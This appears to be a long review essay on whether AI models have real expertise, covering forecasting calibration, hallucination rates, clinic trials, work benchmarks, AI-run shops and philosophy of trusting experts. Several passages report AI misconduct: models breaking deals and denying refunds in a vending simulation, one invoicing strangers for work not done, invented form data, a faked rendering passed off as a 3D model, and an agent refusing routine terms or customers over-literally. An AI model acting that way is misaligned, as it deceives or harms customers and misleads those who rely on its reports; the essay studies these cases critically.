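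Training a model to give calibrated probabilities cannot supply information it doesn't have. Wang and colleagues also tested two models that their developers had trained this way but that do not search. Both scored close to someone who always says 50%.

### A World Cup's worth of feedback

Outcomes might also help a model whose weights never change, if it can reflect on each result and remember the lesson. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, tried something like this with Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok over the tournament's 104 matches. About a day before each match, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of imaginary money. Afterwards it received the final score and wrote down what it had missed or overweighted. Each model stayed in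 one conversation throughout, so its earlier reflections could in principle guide its later forecasts.

None of the four models beat the betting market overall. With three possible results, the Brier score adds up three squared errors, so giving each result a one-third chance scores 0.667. The market scored 0.469 and the models scored between 0.471 and 0.483. The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, usually the market's favourite.

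Ding and colleagues report the 72 group matches and the 32 later knockout matches separately, but do not test whether the models improved. All four models scored better in the knockouts, but so did the market, which suggests that those matches were easier to predict. Compared with the market, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok went from slightly worse to slightly better, and Gemini went from level to clearly worse. The three gains were about 0.01 or less, which luck could easily produce over 32 matches. Ding and colleagues write that the market also led in the knockouts, but their figures put these three models ahead. There is no good evidence that the models learned anything from the results.

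The models may even have learned the wrong lesson from their reflections. When a forecast failed, they most often wrote that they had underestimated the weaker team's defence or overestimated the quality of the favourite's players. These explanations suggest trusting favourites less, but favourites in this tournament won more often than either the models or the betting odds had predicted. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the models made. Expected wins prompt hardly any reflection, so the lessons come mainly from upsets, which prompt a search for reasons to doubt favourites. A person who learned mainly from memorable defeats would make the same mistake, and reviewing a table of all 104 forecasts and results would have corrected it.

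A model could see the market's price and still bet against it. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite, and it lost 18% of the money it staked. Grok almost always bet with the market and made 10%.

### Whether chatbots can tell when they are wrong

A large part of being an expert is knowing when a problem is beyond one's ability. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts*, argue that chatbots cannot do this properly. Experienced people usually find familiar work easy, so unexpected difficulty is a warning. A data analyst who finds that every participant in an experiment gave the same answer will feel that something is wrong before she knows what it is. The paper finds no evidence that chatbots have this feeling. People's confidence is still an unreliable guide to their accuracy, but Cash and Oppenheimer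 point out that the two usually correlate to some extent, often more closely in experts than in novices.

Their argument implies that a chatbot should judge its confidence well when the uncertainty is about the world, because it can use facts such as two football teams' records, but badly when the uncertainty is about its own performance. In an experiment that Cash ran with colleagues, chatbots judged their confidence in forecasts of football games and awards at least as accurately as people did. They did worse at Pictionary, in which players guess what a drawing shows. People judged their performance more accurately after playing than before, because they could remember how hard it had felt, while ChatGPT and Gemini judged theirs less accurately afterwards.

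These were 2024 models, and some of the paper's other examples are now outdated, such as chatbots' trouble with simple addition. Cash and Oppenheimer themselves expected models to get better at monitoring their own thinking. A model may also have a substitute for a feeling of difficulty. Before producing each word, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and these probabilities can indicate how likely an answer is to be right. Yuan and colleagues took their forecasts directly from the probability the small model gave to "yes" relative to "no".

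Recent tests show that models of similar ability differ a good deal in how well their confidence matches their results. Wang and colleagues sorted each model's forecasts into ten bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and measured the gap between the average forecast in each band and the share of events that happened. The average gap was about 6 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5, although their accuracy was almost the same. People are usually overconfident, but the World Cup models were underconfident, at least in a tournament with few upsets. Their first choices won more often than they had forecast.

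They also described their failures differently. When the result it had rated most likely did not happen, Gemini called its forecast "incorrect" 86% of the time and ChatGPT 36% of the time. ChatGPT usually preferred "partially correct". Ding and colleagues treat this as a difference in admitting errors, which seems a little harsh. A forecast that gave the favourite a 55% chance was not exactly wrong if the favourite lost, so "partially correct" may be the better description.

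### Guessing and admitting ignorance

Many questions have an answer that a model either knows or doesn't, and when it doesn't, it can say so. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly.

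*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates differ widely even though all four models are among the most capable available, which suggests that recognising ignorance doesn't come automatically with intelligence.

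Two models with the same knowledge and the same awareness of its limits can have very different hallucination rates if they have different policies on answering from a hunch. Suppose each knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has hunches about the other 40, each with a 10% chance of being right. Both can tell a hunch from something they know. One model answers everything and gets 64 right and 36 wrong, which is a hallucination rate of 100%. The other answers only the 60 it knows and declines the rest, so its rate is 0%.

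Training can set this policy. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses c points and declining scores 0, a model does best to answer whenever its chance of being right is above:

c / (1 + c)

If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses nothing, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if a wrong answer loses nine points, only when it is more than 90% sure. The usual training on maths problems gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it rewards guessing unless the developer adds a penalty. Differences in scoring would explain why models of similar ability differ so much in how often they guess, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish enough about their training to show whether this is the cause.

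A low rate does not prove self-knowledge either. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and be useless, so the rate means little without the number of questions the model got right.

Good calibration and willingness to admit ignorance also seem to be separate traits. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were better calibrated than those of Claude Opus 5.5, but its close successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed more often than Opus 5.5 on factual questions it could not answer. The tests and versions differ, so this is only weak evidence that a model can estimate fairly well how likely it is to be right and still answer as though it were certain. If so, a user could learn more by asking for a probability along with the answer.

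## Whether professional knowledge carries over into professional work

An examiner has already done part of a professional's job by picking out the facts that matter, writing them down clearly and making sure there is an answer. In practice, a patient may not mention her most important symptom, and a client may not know what he wants. So a system could pass every examination in a profession and still be bad at the work, as is true of some people.

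When a model does well in tests but badly at work, there are at least four possible explanations, one of which is that it never had the expertise.

### A vaccination plan that fails

Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, describe a hypothetical student who uses AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy. The analysis is clear, well organised and based on evidence from around the world, but it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, power cuts and low public trust, which would almost certainly make the strategy fail. Turekian and colleagues call this a failure of contextual judgement, and they think people will have to keep supplying that judgement.

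They do not say what the student told the model, which matters a good deal. If the student said that the clinics lose power for six hours a day, and the model still recommended a vaccine that has to stay frozen, then the model lacks skill.

If the student didn't know about the power cuts and nobody had published anything about them, the model lacked local information. Poor communication is also possible, because the student may have known about the power cuts without realising that they mattered, or the model may have warned about refrigeration in a part of its report that the student didn't read. The health ministry may also have had records of every power cut that the model had no tool to search or no permission to see.

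Only a lack of skill counts clearly against the model's expertise. The causes overlap, though, because knowing what to ask is itself a skill. An experienced planner who had been told nothing about refrigeration would ask about it, because she has seen vaccines spoil. One way to separate the causes is to supply whatever was missing and see whether the plan improves. Another is to give a human expert the same prompt and access and see whether she does better.

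### Members of the public with a chatbot

Communication caused much of the trouble in a trial led from the University of Oxford that Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and asked what the condition might be and what the person described should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

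Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without them. The gap was smaller for deciding what to do, which the models alone got right 56.3% of the time and people using them got right less than 44.2% of the time.

People often left out symptoms, as patients do. Models often mentioned a relevant condition along with some irrelevant ones, and people didn't always pick the right one. But poor communication doesn't explain all the bad advice. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain, and one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got advice to seek emergency care. A good doctor would also have asked about the missing symptoms, so some of the poor communication was due to the models' lack of skill.

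UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* concludes that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now, and that human clinicians still do better than chatbots in real situations. Ranji may be right, but no doctors talked to the participants in the Oxford trial, so it can't show how large that advantage is. Developers have since replaced all three models it tested, so a repeat with current ones would be useful.

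### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians know which symptoms to report, so poor communication should be less of a problem for a model that advises them. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried this on a large scale. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and usually work without a doctor, see most of its patients. As an officer types up a visit, a tool called AI Consult reads the notes, comments on them, and shows a red alert if it detects a serious mistake. Penda had earlier used reminders based on fixed rules, which could not cover the variety of cases.

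*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool. OpenAI, Penda's partner in the study, presents the work as a way to close the "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them. But the tool also led officers to write more complete notes, which may account for some of the improvement, because reviewers who rely on notes can't give credit for an examination the officer didn't record.

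A randomised trial then followed patients to see whether they got better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

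Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients whose officer had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officer did not (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect. One likely reason the simple percentages and the adjusted figure point in opposite directions is that the share of patients seen with the tool varied between clinics. At the largest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another clinic the numbers were 237 and 441. If some clinics have sicker patients, the simple percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

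The trial was too small to determine whether the tool prevents failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it prevented about five per 1,000 patients. By the same formula that gave 770 takeovers for the executive, reliably detecting a reduction of that size, from 2.0% to 1.5%, would take about 21,600 patients, more than twice as many as the trial had. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000.

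There was also little room for improvement, since about 98% of patients treated without the tool had no treatment failure. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover whatever the clinician does. So the result is weak evidence against the model's medical skill, but fairly good evidence that advice of this quality does not greatly improve short-term outcomes in clinics like Penda's, which already audit their officers' work.

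The tool's advice was usually sound, but the officers did not act on much of it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that came with red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice about whether to follow it was unjustified 72% of the time.

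Officers also made many mistakes without the tool. In the control group, they correctly gave or withheld antibiotics for 46% of 170 patients with a fever. With the tool, they did so for 42% of 145, which is not a clear difference. Prescribing antibiotics for fever is a strong habit, and the tool could only advise against it.

A model that reads notes can have the knowledge to suggest a check, but it depends on somebody else to examine the patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which the tool prompted Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, to check an infant's heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have missed it on any other day.

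### Comparing finished pieces of work

Office work is easier to study than medicine because researchers can look at what the worker produced instead of waiting for a patient to recover. OpenAI's GDPval uses 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A professional and a model each produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation for the same task, and an expert in the occupation compares the two without knowing which is which.

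The first results came out in 2025. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives "win rates" against professionals, apparently with ties included, of 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, 38.8% for GPT-5 and 12.4% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025, and updated results later put the best model at about 74%. Experts now usually like the best models' work at least as much as a professional's.

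These percentages slightly overstate the models' performance if ties count in their favour. Suppose two equally good accountants do the same 100 tasks, and the judges call 20 of them a tie. Each accountant wins 40, so each "wins or ties" 60% of the time. An equally good model would therefore score 60%, not 50%, and 70.9% is a smaller lead than it seems. Comparing pieces of work one at a time also gives little weight to rare but serious mistakes. An employer would not keep a bookkeeper who paid the wrong supplier one time in ten, even if her spreadsheets were better than her colleagues' the other nine times.

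Newer models don't always do better. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of the test, found in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a chess-style rating scale, which means judges would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task (rounds of acting and reading the result), compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra may have been capable of better work but stopped too early.

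GDPval mostly tests skill, because each task comes with the instructions and files that the worker needs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that such tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. For example, a management accountant spends part of her week finding out which report her boss really wants and why the warehouse's figures are always late, and GDPval does not test that part of her work.

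### Whole freelance projects

Models do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation and game development, and took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. A model succeeds on a project if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's.

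The best model succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out in 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. That sixfold improvement in well under a year is very fast, but Fable 5 still failed on about five projects out of six. The human score for comparison is also below 100%, because a second freelancer would not always match the first one's work.

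In one failed project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. In another, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen block with no surface detail. A human freelancer might also fail to model the bathroom, but one who submitted a fake picture would risk losing the client.

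The main reason for this is a lack of skill, particularly at operating programs built for people who can use a mouse and judge visual details. A lack of tools cannot explain most of it, because each model had a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and, when necessary, a powerful graphics chip. The client's brief and files supplied the information the models needed.

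Models that grade the work have the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then estimated that GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the true figure. To detect the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around. Adding a second model to criticise the first one's drafts improved results, so models can find some of their own faults.

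Long projects were no harder for the models than short ones, so METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, are of little use for judging freelance work in general. The models could not do some jobs that a musician does quickly, such as transcribing a recording, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

### A shop in an office

Running a shop requires a long series of decisions, and a bad one can still cause trouble days later. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers over the office messaging system and paid people to fill the fridge. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) concludes that the company would not have hired the model for the job.

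A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and charged $3 for a cola that was free in the fridge next door. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it agreed and announced that the discounts would end, but it offered them again within days.

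For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, both since replaced, and supplied better tools. The model could see what it had paid for each item, keep records of its customers and collect money before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) found that weeks with a loss became rare, and that the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes. Because Anthropic changed the model and the tools together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. But the model seems to have sold at a loss partly because it lacked tools, since few shopkeepers could price their goods properly without knowing what they had paid.

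The remaining mistakes were mostly in dealing with people. Anthropic added a second model as chief executive to impose discipline, but that model approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When somebody reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. One employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that his colleagues had voted on a name for the chief executive, and it eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job.

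A human would have made some of the errors too. The two models agreed to fix the price of a large January delivery of onions, until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Hardly any human shopkeeper has heard of that law. The minimum wage error is different, because a manager in California would be expected to know the minimum wage. The model very probably knew it too, so the knowing-doing gap may explain the offer.

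The customers were also not typical. Anthropic's staff enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper, and journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had their own machine, went further and talked it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism reports that its purchases included a PlayStation and live fish. People fall for confidence tricks too, but human shopkeepers seldom face so many customers trying to trick them at once.

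### A simulated year

Andon Labs also tests models on a simulated vending machine, which lets the company repeat the same year as often as it likes. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500, finds suppliers, haggles by email and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and it has to deal with late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the model's bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs.

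Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and GPT-6 Astra, the leader in late September 2026, with $15,515. The best models kept working at the same rate all year and bought their stock cheaply. So later models are much better at staying organised over thousands of messages, and poor organisation was one of the shopkeeper's main weaknesses.

The human comparison is less solid than it looks. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's result, and describes this as skilled-human performance. But Andon Labs calculated what a good strategy could earn, and nobody had to carry it out for a simulated year. People usually earn less than a perfect plan would. On the first version of the test, which Andon Labs has retired, the human baseline was only $844, according to IntuitionLabs,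 though the two versions are too different to compare directly.

A high balance can also reflect conduct that would get a manager sacked. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Andon Labs had models compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. The models may not act this way in a real business, since only the final balance counts under the test's instructions, and people bluff in board games too. In a talk at AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs warned that models behave differently in simulations. For example, one reason Claude Fable 5 gave for not paying a customer was that its customers were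 simulated.

### Real customers

Success in the simulation has not yet led to profits outside it. Andon Labs has put models in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The shop has few customers and is losing money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

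The shop's AI manager, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. A human manager would probably have acted sooner, but Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Similarly, the discounts in 2025 came back within days. Better notes would help with both problems, if the model reads them at the right time.

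Models that start businesses from scratch have done no better. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for over $12,000 of work it had not done, and the researchers cancelled all the invoices. Almost every model was idle most of the time.

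Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, was a similar test with newer models and stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. After 77 hours all 15 had lost money, $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of running the models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of funeral programmes and energy reports for builders. Astra sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent very little.

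Astra's predecessor had turned $500 into more than $15,000 in the vending simulation. One explanation is that simulated customers turn up by themselves and buy according to the price, the weather and the day of the week, whereas a new website has no visitors until somebody attracts them. The simulation tests how well a model runs a business that already has customers, but not how well it finds them, which is a large part of what people who start businesses are good at.

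Other failures had different causes. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times, apparently because it lacked permission, or at least was unsure what it was permitted to do. It also showed bad judgement when it read its 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away a customer who wanted a Santa actor, although one was available in time. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on forms, which Fable refused to do. Models therefore still make up facts when a task seems to require them, as the first shopkeeper did with its payment account.

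About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, Fable would have made about 26 sales instead of 11. With the same average price and no extra costs, its five businesses together would have lost about $70 instead of about $1,000. But the typical business has probably been open for more than three days and has some reviews, so not all of this difference is due to a lack of skill. It would be fairer to compare Fable with experienced shopkeepers who had the same $1,000 and 77 hours, and most of them would probably lose money too.

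## When a model should be trusted as an expert

The researchers who tested models in clinics and on freelance projects could ask experts to judge the results. Someone who asks a model about a medical symptom or a lease usually can't do that, and she would have little need to ask if she could judge the answer herself. Socrates raises the same problem in one of Plato's dialogues, when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

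### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between advisers who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the advisers' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

Laypeople can rarely check an expert's arguments, but they can notice when one of two advisers answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of expertise. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. Neither sign is strong evidence of expertise in a language model, because a model replies to every objection within seconds, whether or not it is right, and can usually write an equally polished case for the other side.

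Credentials are useful partly because they usually come with practical experience. Someone who passes the final medical exams has usually also spent years examining patients under supervision, but a model can pass them without having examined anybody.

Bias is sometimes easier for a layperson to spot. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, and 5% of those funded by drug companies did. A model can be biased even though it receives no fee, because its developer may have something to sell, and training on people's ratings can reward the model for telling users what they want to hear.

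Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. To use it, she has to know which of the adviser's past answers were right, and she often can, because many answers become obvious later. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone can check this today, but anyone in the street will be able to on the day. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about engines can see that her car now starts. A model can produce good arguments, pass exams and have other models agree with it while being wrong about the car, but it can't make the car start by being persuasive.

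### When several models agree

Asking several models is cheap, and it is tempting to treat their agreement as confirmation. Goldman shows when this is a mistake.

Suppose a claim seems as likely to be true as false, and an adviser who gets 80% of such questions right says that it is true. The odds become 4 to 1, because this adviser endorses true claims four times as often as false ones. If a second adviser agrees, the odds increase by a factor of:

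P(second agrees | first endorses it, claim true) / P(second agrees | first endorses it, claim false)

If the second adviser is equally good and reaches her own conclusion, this factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If she believes whatever the first adviser believes, the factor is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, so even a thousand such followers would not make him more credible. The factor is also 1 if she follows him only 40% of the time, as long as she is as likely to follow him when he is wrong as when he is right.

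Language models are probably somewhere between independent sources and copies of one source, since they don't copy each other's answers but have read much the same text. If a second model agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, its agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by only about 1.2. That raises a probability of 80% to 83%. Agreement from a person who works from different evidence would raise it much more, even if she were less accurate than the second model.

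### A program that is right but cannot explain why

Philosophers disagree about whether a good track record is enough to trust a model as an expert. Suppose a program classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless. Biopsies show that it is right 95% of the time, compared with 85% for a good skin doctor, but it gives no reasons.

Ferrario and colleagues would deny that this program is an expert, because they think expertise requires understanding. *New Publication*, a summary of their paper from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, adds that the argument covers language models, which can have only weak authority in certain contexts. Even so, a patient would be unwise to prefer the doctor's opinion for this reason alone.

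Understanding matters more when conditions change. If the clinic buys a camera that makes everything slightly redder, a doctor who knows why an irregular border is a bad sign can allow for the change in colour, whereas the program may start making mistakes that nobody expects. The program's record is good evidence of how well it will classify photographs like those it has already seen, but much weaker evidence for others.

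Ferrario and colleagues would have people trust a person together with the AI system that the person has mastered, but a person working with an AI system can do worse than the system alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of doctors who work with AI and found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors who could not scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors' problem was not a lack of explanations, since GPT-4 can explain its answers in fluent English. Ferrario and colleagues could reply that the doctors had not mastered GPT-4, which may well be true, but most people who use these systems have not mastered them either.

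Kerasidou and Kerasidou raise another objection in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*. They argue that medical AI finds correlations while medicine looks for causes, and that AI should therefore remain one of the doctor's tools. A stable correlation is enough to decide whether a mole is cancerous, but it is often not enough to choose a treatment, as the drugs for irregular heartbeats showed.

Boisseau rejects the comparison between AI systems and human experts, and someone who agrees might treat the mole program as an instrument, like a thermometer. Majszak and Sartori reply that something can be both an instrument and an expert. For example, a clinic can test the program on a thousand known cases, as it would test an instrument, and get a second opinion when its answer looks odd, as it would with a doctor.

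In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human advisers, without deciding whether they have beliefs or intentions. This practical approach makes Goldman's list usable here, though the comparison fails in places. For example, a thousand copies of the program will all make the same mistake about a photograph, whereas a thousand doctors' mistakes will differ.

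### Whether to replace one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons for a belief, not just add to them. Lange explains that the case for this depends on track records. If the program is right more often than the doctor, she seems to do best by always adopting its answer, because mixing in her own opinion will lower her accuracy.

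Lange thinks this is too simple, especially for AI. An authority may not know everything that the user knows, and a system's impressive record can lead users to assume that its answer already accounts for their reasons. People who are used to a bad authority find it hard to notice that it is bad. A doctor who sets aside her own reasons and accepts an unexplained answer is left with no reasons.

He would treat the system's answer as one strong reason among others. The user should normally accept it, but should hold back if the question is outside the field in which the system has been validated, if there are signs of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if the user knows something that the system probably did not consider.

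Whether a doctor gains by overruling the mole program depends on how often she is right when she does. Suppose she and the program assess the same 2,000 patients and make their mistakes independently. They disagree about 370 patients, and the program is right about 285 of these and the doctor about 85. If she always accepts the program's answer, she is right 1,900 times. If she overrules it 40 times, because she has information it lacks, and is right in 30 of those cases, her total rises to 1,920. But if she overrules it 200 times and is right in only 60, her total falls to 1,820.

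So Lange's exceptions help only if the user is right in more than half of the cases where she uses them. She also has to guess whether the program has already allowed for her reason for making an exception. If she sees that the patient has drawn on the mole with a pen, the ink may well have caused the program to make an error. But the program has probably detected an irregular border too, so she should not count it twice. An explanation of the program's output could show her which of her reasons it had missed, and lacking that information may be the greatest practical disadvantage of using a program that doesn't explain itself.

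Doctors do not seem to be very good at deciding when to follow an AI's advice. In the Kenyan clinics, reviewers thought most of the officers' decisions to follow or ignore an alert were unjustified. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and another in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. People apparently ignore good advice and follow bad advice, so telling them to trust AI more, or less, would not solve the problem.

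A clinic could test how well its doctors judge when to overrule the program by recording every time they do so and comparing their answers with the biopsies. If the doctors were wrong more than half the time, Zagzebski's rule would be better for the patients.

### Having to answer for mistakes

*We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a widely held view that scientists who depend on one another's work need trust as well as reliability, and can trust only those they can hold accountable. A doctor who misses a cancer may have to explain herself to the patient, a court or a medical board, and could lose her licence, but losing a licence wouldn't matter to a program.

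Having something to lose does not by itself make anyone skilled, as experienced stockbrokers show, but it can improve a profession by removing its worst members. A surgeon who is still operating after 20 years has at least not had results bad enough for someone to stop her. This works only where other people can see the mistakes, and such fields already give good feedback.

Consequences can also make judgement worse. Goldman's example is an expert witness whom defendants regularly hire and who has to give strong testimony today to be hired again. Similarly, a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan the patient does not need.

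For a layperson, accountability is valuable mainly as evidence that a model is reliable. Suppose a company charges £10 for a model's answer to a tax question and promises to pay £1,000 whenever an answer is wrong. It will lose money if more than 1% of the answers are wrong, so the promise suggests that the company has measured the error rate and found it to be lower. This reasoning holds even if the model doesn't care about anything, as long as customers find out when an answer is wrong, which they usually will from the tax office.

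Accountability also gives people recourse. A patient whose doctor was negligent can get compensation, even if the prospect of paying it did not improve the doctor's judgement. Sánchez points out that with AI, responsibility spreads across the developer, the hospital and the doctor who used the system. Each can then blame the others, unless a contract or law settles in advance who pays.

### Who will check the models

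Lange thinks people will keep their skills if they weigh a system's answers for themselves, but gradually lose those skills if they simply pass the answers on. According to Scientific American, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses in a US survey worry about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, which at the end of 2021 introduced a program for spotting growths. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The program switched on or off automatically according to the date, so they also worked without it.

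In the three months before the doctors began using the program, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days when the program was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not eliminate it.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues also note that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as would be expected if those initial rates were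 partly luck.

Another of their figures is harder to explain as a simple loss of unaided skill. On days when the program was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before it arrived. Either they had become less careful even with its help, or the patients or the pace of work had changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost exactly the same per patient.

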